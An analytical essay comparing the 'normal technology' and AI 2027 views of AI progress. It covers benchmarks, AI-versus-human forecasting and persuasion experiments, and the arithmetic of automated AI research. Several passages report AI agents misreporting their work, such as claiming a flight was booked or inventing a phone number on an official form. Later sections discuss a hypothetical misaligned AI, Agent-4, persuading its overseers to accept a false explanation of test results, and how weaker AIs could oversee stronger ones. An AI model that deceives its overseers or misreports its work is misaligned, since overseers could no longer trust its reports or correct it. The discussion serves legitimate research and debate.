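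Farrell does not offer this as a compromise, and it does not settle the dispute about control. If a system could pursue its own aims against human opposition, comparing it to a bureaucracy would not be very reassuring. He acknowledges that anyone convinced by *AI 2027* will regard the social upheavals that interest him as "irrelevant froth", because they think the real question is whether any people will be left in a few decades.

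## One definition of strong AGI, two imagined systems

In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two teams agreed on one definition of strong AGI and then wrote down what each side thought would follow from it. The statement gives a clearer view of what they imagine than surveys do, which leave it unclear what respondents picture when they read about future AI.

The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted in July 2025. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent it looking for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none, which suggests that waiting a year or two may not settle the dispute. Carlini then brought the wider group together and drafted a statement from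 his conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until they thought it represented their views.

### What each side pictures

The statement describes strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that match or beat top humans at learning, adapting, generalising and working together, and that "operate autonomously" just as well. They could do nearly anything a person can to the same standard, but faster and more cheaply.

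Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen see today's models as early versions of such a system. They picture AI companies building it by improving those models and then having the models take over the research. They expect progress to be continuous but to speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. In its earlier reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project compared this to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

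Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will develop strong AGI in a laboratory, for example by making language models bigger. They see AGI of any kind as a joint property of a system and its environment. They gave an example in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If society refuses, the AI can't do the whole job, however capable it is.

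Besides this point about what the word should mean, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that such a system would have to learn from real use, as self-driving cars did, and that this limits how quickly anyone could develop it. The AI Futures Project replied that this assumes AI will stay bad at learning from small amounts of experience. A teenager can learn to drive within months by practising occasionally, and the quickest learners drive tolerably after 10 to 20 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently would still need feedback, but perhaps only weeks of it. ChatGPT also has a few hundred million conversations a day, which would give such an AI a lot of experience to learn from.

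This is a good answer to the idea of a fixed speed limit, but it doesn't show that the limit will move soon. A teenager comes to the first lesson with years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and it is unclear how much of that a model can get from its training data. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people or whole economies, and even a fast learner has to wait for the results. A reader commenting on the statement asked Narayanan and Kapoor whether they thought it extremely unlikely that an AI could handle complex travel booking after seeing 10 examples instead of 10,000. That may be the most useful version of the disagreement because it could be tested.

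The words "operate autonomously" in the definition are also ambiguous, because they could mean that a system is able to work alone or that people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor had found the same confusion in a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His definition starts with abilities such as proving unsolved theorems, then adds ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. A system can prove a theorem by itself, but it can order materials only if somebody gives it an account and a budget.

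Suppose a company had a model that beat top humans on every test and in every simulated job anyone could devise, but no customer had ever used it. *AI 2027* would presumably call it strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody could know yet. The disagreement is only verbal until the company puts the model to work in a hospital or a shipping firm it has never encountered. The model might then learn the job about as fast as an excellent new employee, or it might need years of correction in each new place.

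### Agreement on an "if"

Both teams accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology. They reason that when a machine takes over one task, people usually move to another, and when AI speeds up one part of research, another part usually holds up the rest. Strong AGI would break this pattern because, by definition, it would also be better than people at moving to the new tasks.

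The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, and therefore that AI will probably stop being normal. Narayanan and Kapoor read the same sentence as describing how they could be wrong. If strong AGI arrives that soon, they write, the normal-technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". The teams agree about what would follow from early strong AGI but disagree about how likely it is, so neither conceded anything by signing.

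Still, the statement makes the normal-technology worldview easier to prove wrong, because it adds an outcome and a rough deadline. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework might still hold if strong AGI arrived more gradually, though they think that outcome is too far off to plan for. They also think people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, so they might well dispute that it had arrived.

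"AGI is not a milestone" contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a dispute. The bomb's explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and its effect on the war was immediate. They think AGI will bring neither unmistakable proof of success nor immediate effects. They imagine a much more competent version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025 that could search the web and use tools. Asked to play chess, it would download a chess program and beat any human. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many ordinary tasks.

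They also argue that every kind of definition has a serious flaw. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That describes the state of the economy, so no laboratory can test for it in advance. Other definitions depend on whether a machine truly understands or reasons, which is hard to observe. Most rely on test scores. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 per cent chance by 2040. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that the definition sets a low bar.

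The argument is a good case against treating a company's announcement of AGI as a reason to act, but it is less convincing as an argument that nothing abrupt can happen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that recursive self-improvement might cause some sudden effects, and they want early warning of it, but they say AGI definitions don't capture it. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises people who use "AGI" to predict a sudden change to name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as a human. Her advice fits both sides. The joint definition combines several such milestones, which could arrive years apart.

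### What both teams expected by 2029

In their shared forecasts, the teams expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years. A benchmark is a standard set of test problems, and AI saturates it by matching or beating human experts on all of them. The teams thought that by 2027 or 2028 a single system might saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, without special tuning for each test. These benchmarks include Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge, and SWE-bench, which uses real software faults. The teams thought the system might also saturate ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to test general reasoning, including its third version.

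They also said that none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably handle the request "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. They compared the AI with a travel agent, who might choose an inconvenient departure time but would not send the customer to London. An AI might get lost on the website, fail to buy the ticket and then claim to have bought it. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would fix such flaws plausibly within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

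For early 2029 both teams expected a world that looks basically like 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. They all thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before then, although the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely". Their medians, the years by which each thought strong AGI as likely as not, had moved later since they published the scenario:

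| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, as Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

Words like "possible" and "not that surprised" rule out very little. A person could accept both statements while giving each outcome a 20 per cent chance. The forecasts are still a reason not to conclude that strong AGI has arrived just because AI saturates the benchmarks, or that progress has stopped just because AI bungles a booking in 2029.

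### How high scores and missed flights can coexist

Some benchmarks have poor construct validity. GPT-4's bar exam score, for example, was weak evidence of whether it could practise law. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem goes beyond badly chosen exams, because the tasks that are easiest to score tend to be the least informative about a job. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because each request has a correct answer. Court filings are hard to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy, yet automating them would change the profession far more.

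Their example from medicine is a tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tests partly measured how well the software could follow a diagnosis a doctor had already made.

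Benchmark scores also become less informative as developers train towards them. In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues pointed out in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to optimise. Some leading evaluation platforms double as training platforms. They add that most solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests would not satisfy the software's maintainers. Benchmarks can also understate AI's abilities, for example when an agent capable of a task fails because a CAPTCHA blocks it.

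The other reason is the capability-reliability gap. Suppose an agent books the right flight 80 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. Over five attempts, it has a better than 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding every time. A company can therefore truthfully demonstrate that its agent books flights, even though customers can't trust it to do so. The success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are, since arriving an hour late and arriving in the wrong country both count as one error.

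*AI 2027* accepts that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, but holds that the gap is smaller. It treats RE-Bench, a set of problems in machine-learning research, and HCAST, a set mostly of software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. This exception is reasonable because a benchmark can resemble much of AI research far more closely than an exam resembles legal work. Much of the research is done on a computer and produces results a computer can score, although choosing what to investigate is harder to score.

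The *AI 2027* team's forecasting model had relied on time horizons, a measure of how long a coding task AI can complete. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. That brings them closer to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued in 2025 that the only sure way to find out whether an application is useful is to build it and test it with professionals. But Narayanan and Kapoor want such tests in many occupations, while the *AI 2027* team cares mostly about software engineering.

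### The forecasts after a year

The forecast about benchmarks has held up so far. In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that models had begun to saturate most major benchmarks and were close to saturating many of the harder versions introduced to replace them. They also cited a study by several members of their group, which found that AI agents' average accuracy had risen drastically while their reliability had improved much more slowly. Both results fit what the two teams expected, but they are weak evidence about whether the gap will still be there in 2029.

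Kapoor and colleagues also tried a task closer to booking a flight than to taking an exam. They asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant publishing a privacy policy, filling in forms and passing Apple's review. The agent succeeded, but it lost track of where the right login details were and invented a phone number for the reviewers. One of these errors needed human help. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it.

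Supporters of either worldview can cite this result, because the agent got through a real company's bureaucracy almost alone but also made up a phone number on an official form. The experiment can't measure reliability, because it was a single run in which people could step in to help. Kapoor and colleagues designed it that way to find out what agents can do at their best, so that others have time to prepare before the ability becomes common. They told Apple about the result a month before publishing, since anyone able to do this once could flood its app store with thousands of apps.

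Results on longer projects are similarly uneven. Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. In an experiment begun in June 2025, another Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. A later version made a weekly profit until journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving everything away. Automatic tests can catch most of a compiler's mistakes, whereas an agent running a shop has to deal with customers who press it for discounts.

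The forecast that AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 already looks doubtful. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter *AI #196*, reported in November that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Whether AI did this "independently" is debatable, since a human took part, and mathematics is not quite what most people mean by science. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Narayanan and Kapoor have long said that AI can advance fast where feedback is quick and easy to get, as AlphaZero did in chess. So if the proof holds up, it counts against the forecast they signed more than against their worldview. They would have more to explain if AI did the same in a field that depends on slow experiments.

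The forecast about dates has fared worst. For a while the evidence suggested a delay. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. But by April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

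Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their forecast sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought an AI better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that could do this would be close to the statement's definition of strong AGI, so they no longer seem to hold the shared view that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.

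The main reason for the change was a new outside estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that these would change the main conclusions. Since one report changed the forecast this much, another could reverse the change. Nothing suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor have moved in the same direction. Their June 2026 essay is titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. In the joint statement, they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The two camps' near-term forecasts were too similar to argue about in July 2025, but now differ a good deal.

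### The missing indicators

At the end of the statement, the two teams said they were working together on metrics that would help distinguish a future like *AI 2027* from a normal one before either arrived. No joint set seems to have followed. The closest thing is probably CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project behind the App Store experiment. Its members hold a range of views about the future of AI and include Kapoor and Narayanan, but none of the *AI 2027* authors.

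Part of the difficulty is that the two sides would want to measure different things. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the capability thresholds their leaderboard would track are necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient. If AI crossed several and little changed, that would support their argument about barriers outside the technology. *AI 2027* focuses mainly on the share of AI research done by AI, which could rise steeply inside a few companies while every other field looked the same.

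Other researchers have proposed overlapping indicators. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes as indicators the share of AI research and engineering tasks that AI has largely taken over and whether AI contributes new research directions. It recommends using such indicators as a shared vocabulary for regular assessment and advises against using them to trigger responses automatically. CRUX plans an experiment to evaluate the automation of AI research.

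## Whether AI can beat people at forecasting and persuasion

Even without shared indicators, other people can check one prediction in "AI as Normal Technology", about how well AI can forecast political events and persuade people. Researchers have since compared AI with skilled humans at both. The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on this prediction, because the outside safeguards they rely on look much weaker if an AI system can out-think and out-talk the people running them.

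### The prediction and its premises

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They apply this particularly to teams of humans, especially if "augmented with simple automated tools".

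These qualifications rule out many apparent counterexamples. AI could beat every individual forecaster but not a trained team whose software averages its members' estimates. It could win by a margin too small to matter. It could change people's minds about tax policy without getting anyone to do something that harms them. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the wording is still loose, because they are unsure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poor calibration (events they call 80 per cent likely may not happen 80 per cent of the time) and persuaders' limited patience.

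The argument that AI can't do much better than people at forecasting and persuasion assumes that human ability includes the tools people use, and that people already perform close to the irreducible error in both fields. Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. If both assumptions are true, a better AI has very little room to improve on a good team.

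Chess is an exception because fast calculation wins games. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human working with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. When a real-world job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the whole system.

### Alexander's reply, and the answer to it

In his reply for the AI Futures Project, Scott Alexander accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. He doubts that there is a single human level at all. The best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world, who eventually loses to someone with better equipment. He compares treating the current champion as the limit of what is possible to clocking the fastest sprinter at 25 miles an hour and concluding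 that this is the speed of light.

The best forecasting has improved repeatedly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study the subject seriously around 1985 and eventually identified superforecasters, who beat the previous best. Around 2015, Metaculus developed better ways to weight and combine many people's predictions. Alexander suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at single superforecasters in 2010 and at teams without software in 2020. He adds that evolution on the savanna did not select for the best possible forecasting. On persuasion, he asks whether someone who had seen only their own village could have imagined a person as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

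Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that he had taken "human ability" to mean biological ability, an interpretation their essay set out to reject. They asked whether he thought they expected a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections. They consider rising human performance central to their view, because people keep acquiring better tools, some of which will come from AI.

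The complaint is fair about the savanna but less so about the rest. Most of Alexander's history concerns methods and software, and he credits them with choosing teams with tools as their standard. But they can accept all of that history, because human forecasters used each new method and improved with it. The history would count against them only if the next improvement were one that people could not adopt.

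### Whether superintelligence is a coherent idea

This exchange reflects Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that people absorb other intelligences into their own by using them, so there is no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people who use AI.

The mock paper on "super-sized machines", which Alexander cites to defend the concept, also parodies this argument. A person standing on top of a train may be larger than either the train or the person alone, but that is no reason to deny that trains are larger than people.

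The joke is a good reply to the claim of incoherence but a weaker one to the practical point, because someone who wants to know what people can achieve should count their machines. But a person on top of a train goes where the train goes. A team can always copy a loyal AI's answer, so it need never do worse than the AI, but it can't safely do that if the AI has aims of its own, like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The claim that no AI surpasses people with AI therefore assumes that the AI remains a tool, which is the two sides' main disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor do mention having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones, which would help as long as the simpler systems could follow what the others were doing.

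Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition seems coherent enough, because someone could check whether a system meets it task by task, and the result would be clear for most tasks. Whether such a system is possible is a separate question that needs evidence, and the prediction about forecasting and persuasion supplies some. Even if that prediction held permanently, it would not show that superintelligence is impossible, because "nearly all" allows a few exceptions. Alexander grants that forecasting may be closer to its theoretical maximum than energy generation is.

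### What "irreducible" depends on

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster says *f*. The score is (1 − *f*)² with probability *p*, and *f*² otherwise, so on average it is

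*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The first term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the irreducible error, which no forecast can change, and the second is the forecaster's own error.

If the available polls imply that the incumbent has a 70 per cent chance of winning in each of a large set of elections, a perfect forecaster predicts 0.7 and has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If people already predict 0.6, their average squared error is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so even a flawless machine can improve on them by only 0.01.

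Now suppose someone pays for better polls, which show that the incumbent has a 90 per cent chance in half the elections and a 50 per cent chance in the other half. The average is still 70 per cent, but the lowest possible score is 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 overall. The new information has lowered the "irreducible" error by 0.04, four times what the perfect forecaster gained by better judgement.

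Much of the disagreement is about whether to hold the available information fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor do, and ask what extra computing power would add. They think the calculations in forecasting are fairly simple, so a trained team with modest software can get almost everything useful out of the data. In Alexander's history, both data and methods improve, so the limit on accuracy keeps moving. The guide also says this limit moves, and gives better polling as an example. The original essay added to the confusion by attributing the error to the "inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", which sounds like a fixed property of elections.

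The two worldviews do disagree about information that is public but takes people far too long to read. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, gives two examples. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

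Both sides had the same information in the sense that a human team could have read the same documents, but in practice the team would have run out of time. If reading speed separates the 90 per cent elections from the 50 per cent ones, forecasting is more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor think. They could rightly reply that a team can also use software to translate and search. But the software that does this well is now a language model, and it is a stretch to call that one of the "simple automated tools".

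### AI against professional forecasters

In February, Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval, a continuing comparison of AI and human forecasters. Metaculus projected that AI could overtake the site's wider community by April and its selected Pro Forecasters, who were clearly ahead at the time, by mid-2027.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten Pros with a team of the ten best bots and found no clear difference. The Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. In the same comparison, the bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

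This comes closest to a test of the forecasting prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it, because the humans were trained and worked as a team. The fit is imperfect because FutureEval's questions cover science, health and technology as well as geopolitics, and because it is unclear what tools the Pros used. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. But AI had not meaningfully outperformed the trained team, so the prediction holds on this evidence.

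Both sides would also expect a tie at this point. AI should catch up with good teams and then stop improving if those teams are near the irreducible error, or pass them if they are not. The bots gained almost 19 points in a year and then about one more, which looks like a limit, but the last change was too small to distinguish from chance. Results from another few seasons should be more informative than the tie.

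Individual results were less even, with Pros taking the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Most bots were far worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the Pros.

AI has done better in open competition. On 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Such systems often combine language models from several companies, which investigate parts of a question and debate the answer. Their owners can also wipe a system's memory, give it only the information available at some past date, and see which instructions would have produced better forecasts, which can't be done with a human forecaster.

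The Cup is weaker evidence against the prediction than it sounds, because the AI beat hundreds of individual entrants rather than a trained team that pools its estimates. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes strong AI results in such tournaments as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests, even though its author's company had come third in the spring Cup.

Luck matters a good deal in any short contest. In the election example, the perfect forecaster beats the one who says 0.6 by 0.01 on average, but on a single question either wins by 0.07 or loses by 0.13. It would take roughly 340 independent questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI and skilled humans statistically indistinguishable on its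 test, ForecastBench, but either could still have a modest advantage that the test did not detect.

Alexander makes a bolder claim in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He is more cautious about conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them. The experts he consulted thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on them. Governments would care most about conditional questions, since they usually want to know what a policy would change.

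Alexander had earlier pointed to trading profits. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, he believed a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hindustan Times reports $1.94 million for what appears to be the same run and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The figure is impressive, but people seldom hear about the traders who did less well. Beating a market's prices is also different from beating a trained team that has worked on the same question.

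If AI clearly and repeatedly beat the Pros on political questions, that would refute the prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor let the human side use tools, so a team could match AI indefinitely by asking an AI and copying its answer. It would then be more useful to compare the AI alone with the AI plus people. If the people added nothing, the prediction would technically hold even though AI had surpassed people at forecasting, as it has at chess.

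### AI against debaters and fundraisers

The persuasion evidence is more one-sided. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting by text with a human or an AI. They weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

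The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for bonuses, with a top prize of £1,000. The figures below are in percentage points of agreement.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion against the control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
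| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

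The gap closed when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the restriction, the measured difference in persuasion between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, give or take 1.7 points. The restriction also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 a conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

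In the fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with an AI to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

None of this tests the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. People lose nothing by changing an opinion about policy in a survey. Donating does cost them money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected this kind of test. They criticised an earlier study of dangerous AI capabilities, in which people could forfeit a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. A donation of up to £1 is an even weaker test. The AI's effect on opinions also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on giving was undetectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

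The results are harder to reconcile with the premise that trained people already persuade about as well as anyone could. In text chats with strangers, an AI was much more persuasive than some of the best debaters in the world. Most of its advantage seems to have come from speed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the AI argued no better than the debaters and only typed faster, and the results from the slowed-down version support this. But they had written that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and they had chosen persuasion as an area where AI would have no great advantage.

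Their better defence concerns tools. The experiments disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans. A debater with a searchable file of prepared paragraphs would have a "simple automated tool" and could send far more claims per minute. The experiments included no such tool, so they compared AI with largely unaided people.

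The prediction would be difficult to test directly, since no ethics board would let researchers persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. The phrase "against their own self-interest" is also puzzling, because victims of investment fraud act against their interest while believing the opposite. In such cases the persuader mainly has to get a false claim accepted. The experiments are discouraging on this point, because the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Getting someone to hand over their savings would still be much harder, because people check more carefully when they have more to lose.

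The persuasion that worries people about Agent-4 doesn't require anyone to act against their own interests either. Its overseers would only have to accept a reassuring explanation of some odd test results, at a company that would profit if the explanation were true. An AI could be very good at that even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction held, so the prediction is less reassuring about control than they suggest. The result for the slowed-down AI gives their view more support. An overseer can limit how much a system writes and take a day to check its claims, which would remove much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

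## AI that does AI research

The contests with forecasters and debaters compare people with the AI of a given year. People with the superintelligence worldview care more about how fast AI will improve after that, and they expect the fastest improvement once AI companies hand AI research over to AI. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project called this the "key point of disagreement" and complained that their essay treated it as a somewhat minor issue.

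"AI automates AI research" can describe very different events. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) described two extremes, either of which a company could announce as recursive self-improvement. In one, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, a program tests them all, and the company keeps the ones that work. Narayanan regards this as a glorified version of the automatic tuning that engineers have used for years. In the other, AI replaces the creativity of everyone who contributes to the field, hundreds of thousands of people around the world.

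### From coder to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) supplied the numbers behind this part of *AI 2027*. It starts from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer but thirty times faster. Five per cent of the company's computing power is enough to run thirty copies for every human researcher. People still decide which experiments are worth running, until a superhuman AI researcher takes over that job too. A superintelligent AI researcher is about twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above a typical one at a leading company. A superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best humans at every cognitive task.

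For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would need without help from AI or extra computing power for training. They then guessed how much AI would speed the work up. A speed-up of 5 means the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in five weeks without AI.

| Milestone | Date in the "race" ending | Research speed-up | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
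|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years (with a 15% chance of no time at all) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | |

Each stage is about five times as long, in human years, as the one before. But the company's speed-up at the start of each stage grows at least as quickly, from 5 to 25 to 250. If the speed-up stayed constant within each stage, the three stages would last about ten, nine and five months. Because it rises during each stage, the median forecast for all three stages is about a year.

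The argument for an intelligence explosion is that AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. If difficulty grew faster, each stage would take longer than the last, and there would be no explosion even if AI did all the research.

The inputs are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 per cent range for how long the last stage would take humans alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and in December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Still, the argument holds even if the inputs are quite far off. If the speed-up stopped rising at 25 times, the last two stages would take about four and a half years, which is slow for an intelligence explosion but still very fast.

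Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a position between the two camps. Runaway self-improvement requires that AI keep producing better AI, that each new model bring a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process lose no efficiency as it repeats. Interconnects expects models to become central to AI research, but it expects friction to undermine all three conditions and keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Even without runaway self-improvement, it expects momentous and socially destabilising changes within a few years.

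### The last tenth of the work

Kokotajlo and Lifland think a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only five times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times faster but can't speed up the other 10. The 90 days shrink to 0.9, the project takes 10.9 days, and the whole runs about 9 times faster. If AI sped up everything 100-fold, the project would take one day. In general, if a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the overall speed-up is

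1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Making the fast part even faster soon stops helping, because the rest takes as long as before. In the example, an AI that did the 90 days of work instantly would make the whole project only ten times faster.

The same formula shows how much the later stages of *AI 2027* require. For research to go 25 times faster, at most 4 of the original 100 days can remain at the old speed, even if the rest of the work takes no time. For a 250-fold speed-up, the limit is less than half a day, and for a 2,000-fold speed-up, it is a little over an hour. The two worldviews therefore disagree much more about whether the remaining 10 days can be sped up than about the 90.

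In the *AI 2027* view, a later AI will do the remaining tenth of the work, and will need fewer experiments once it can choose them better than people can. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside analysis of the scenario, describes one way to reach a 2,500-fold speed-up. The AI would have to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have wasted half of them, and use 1/25 of the computing power per experiment. Second Thoughts says any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

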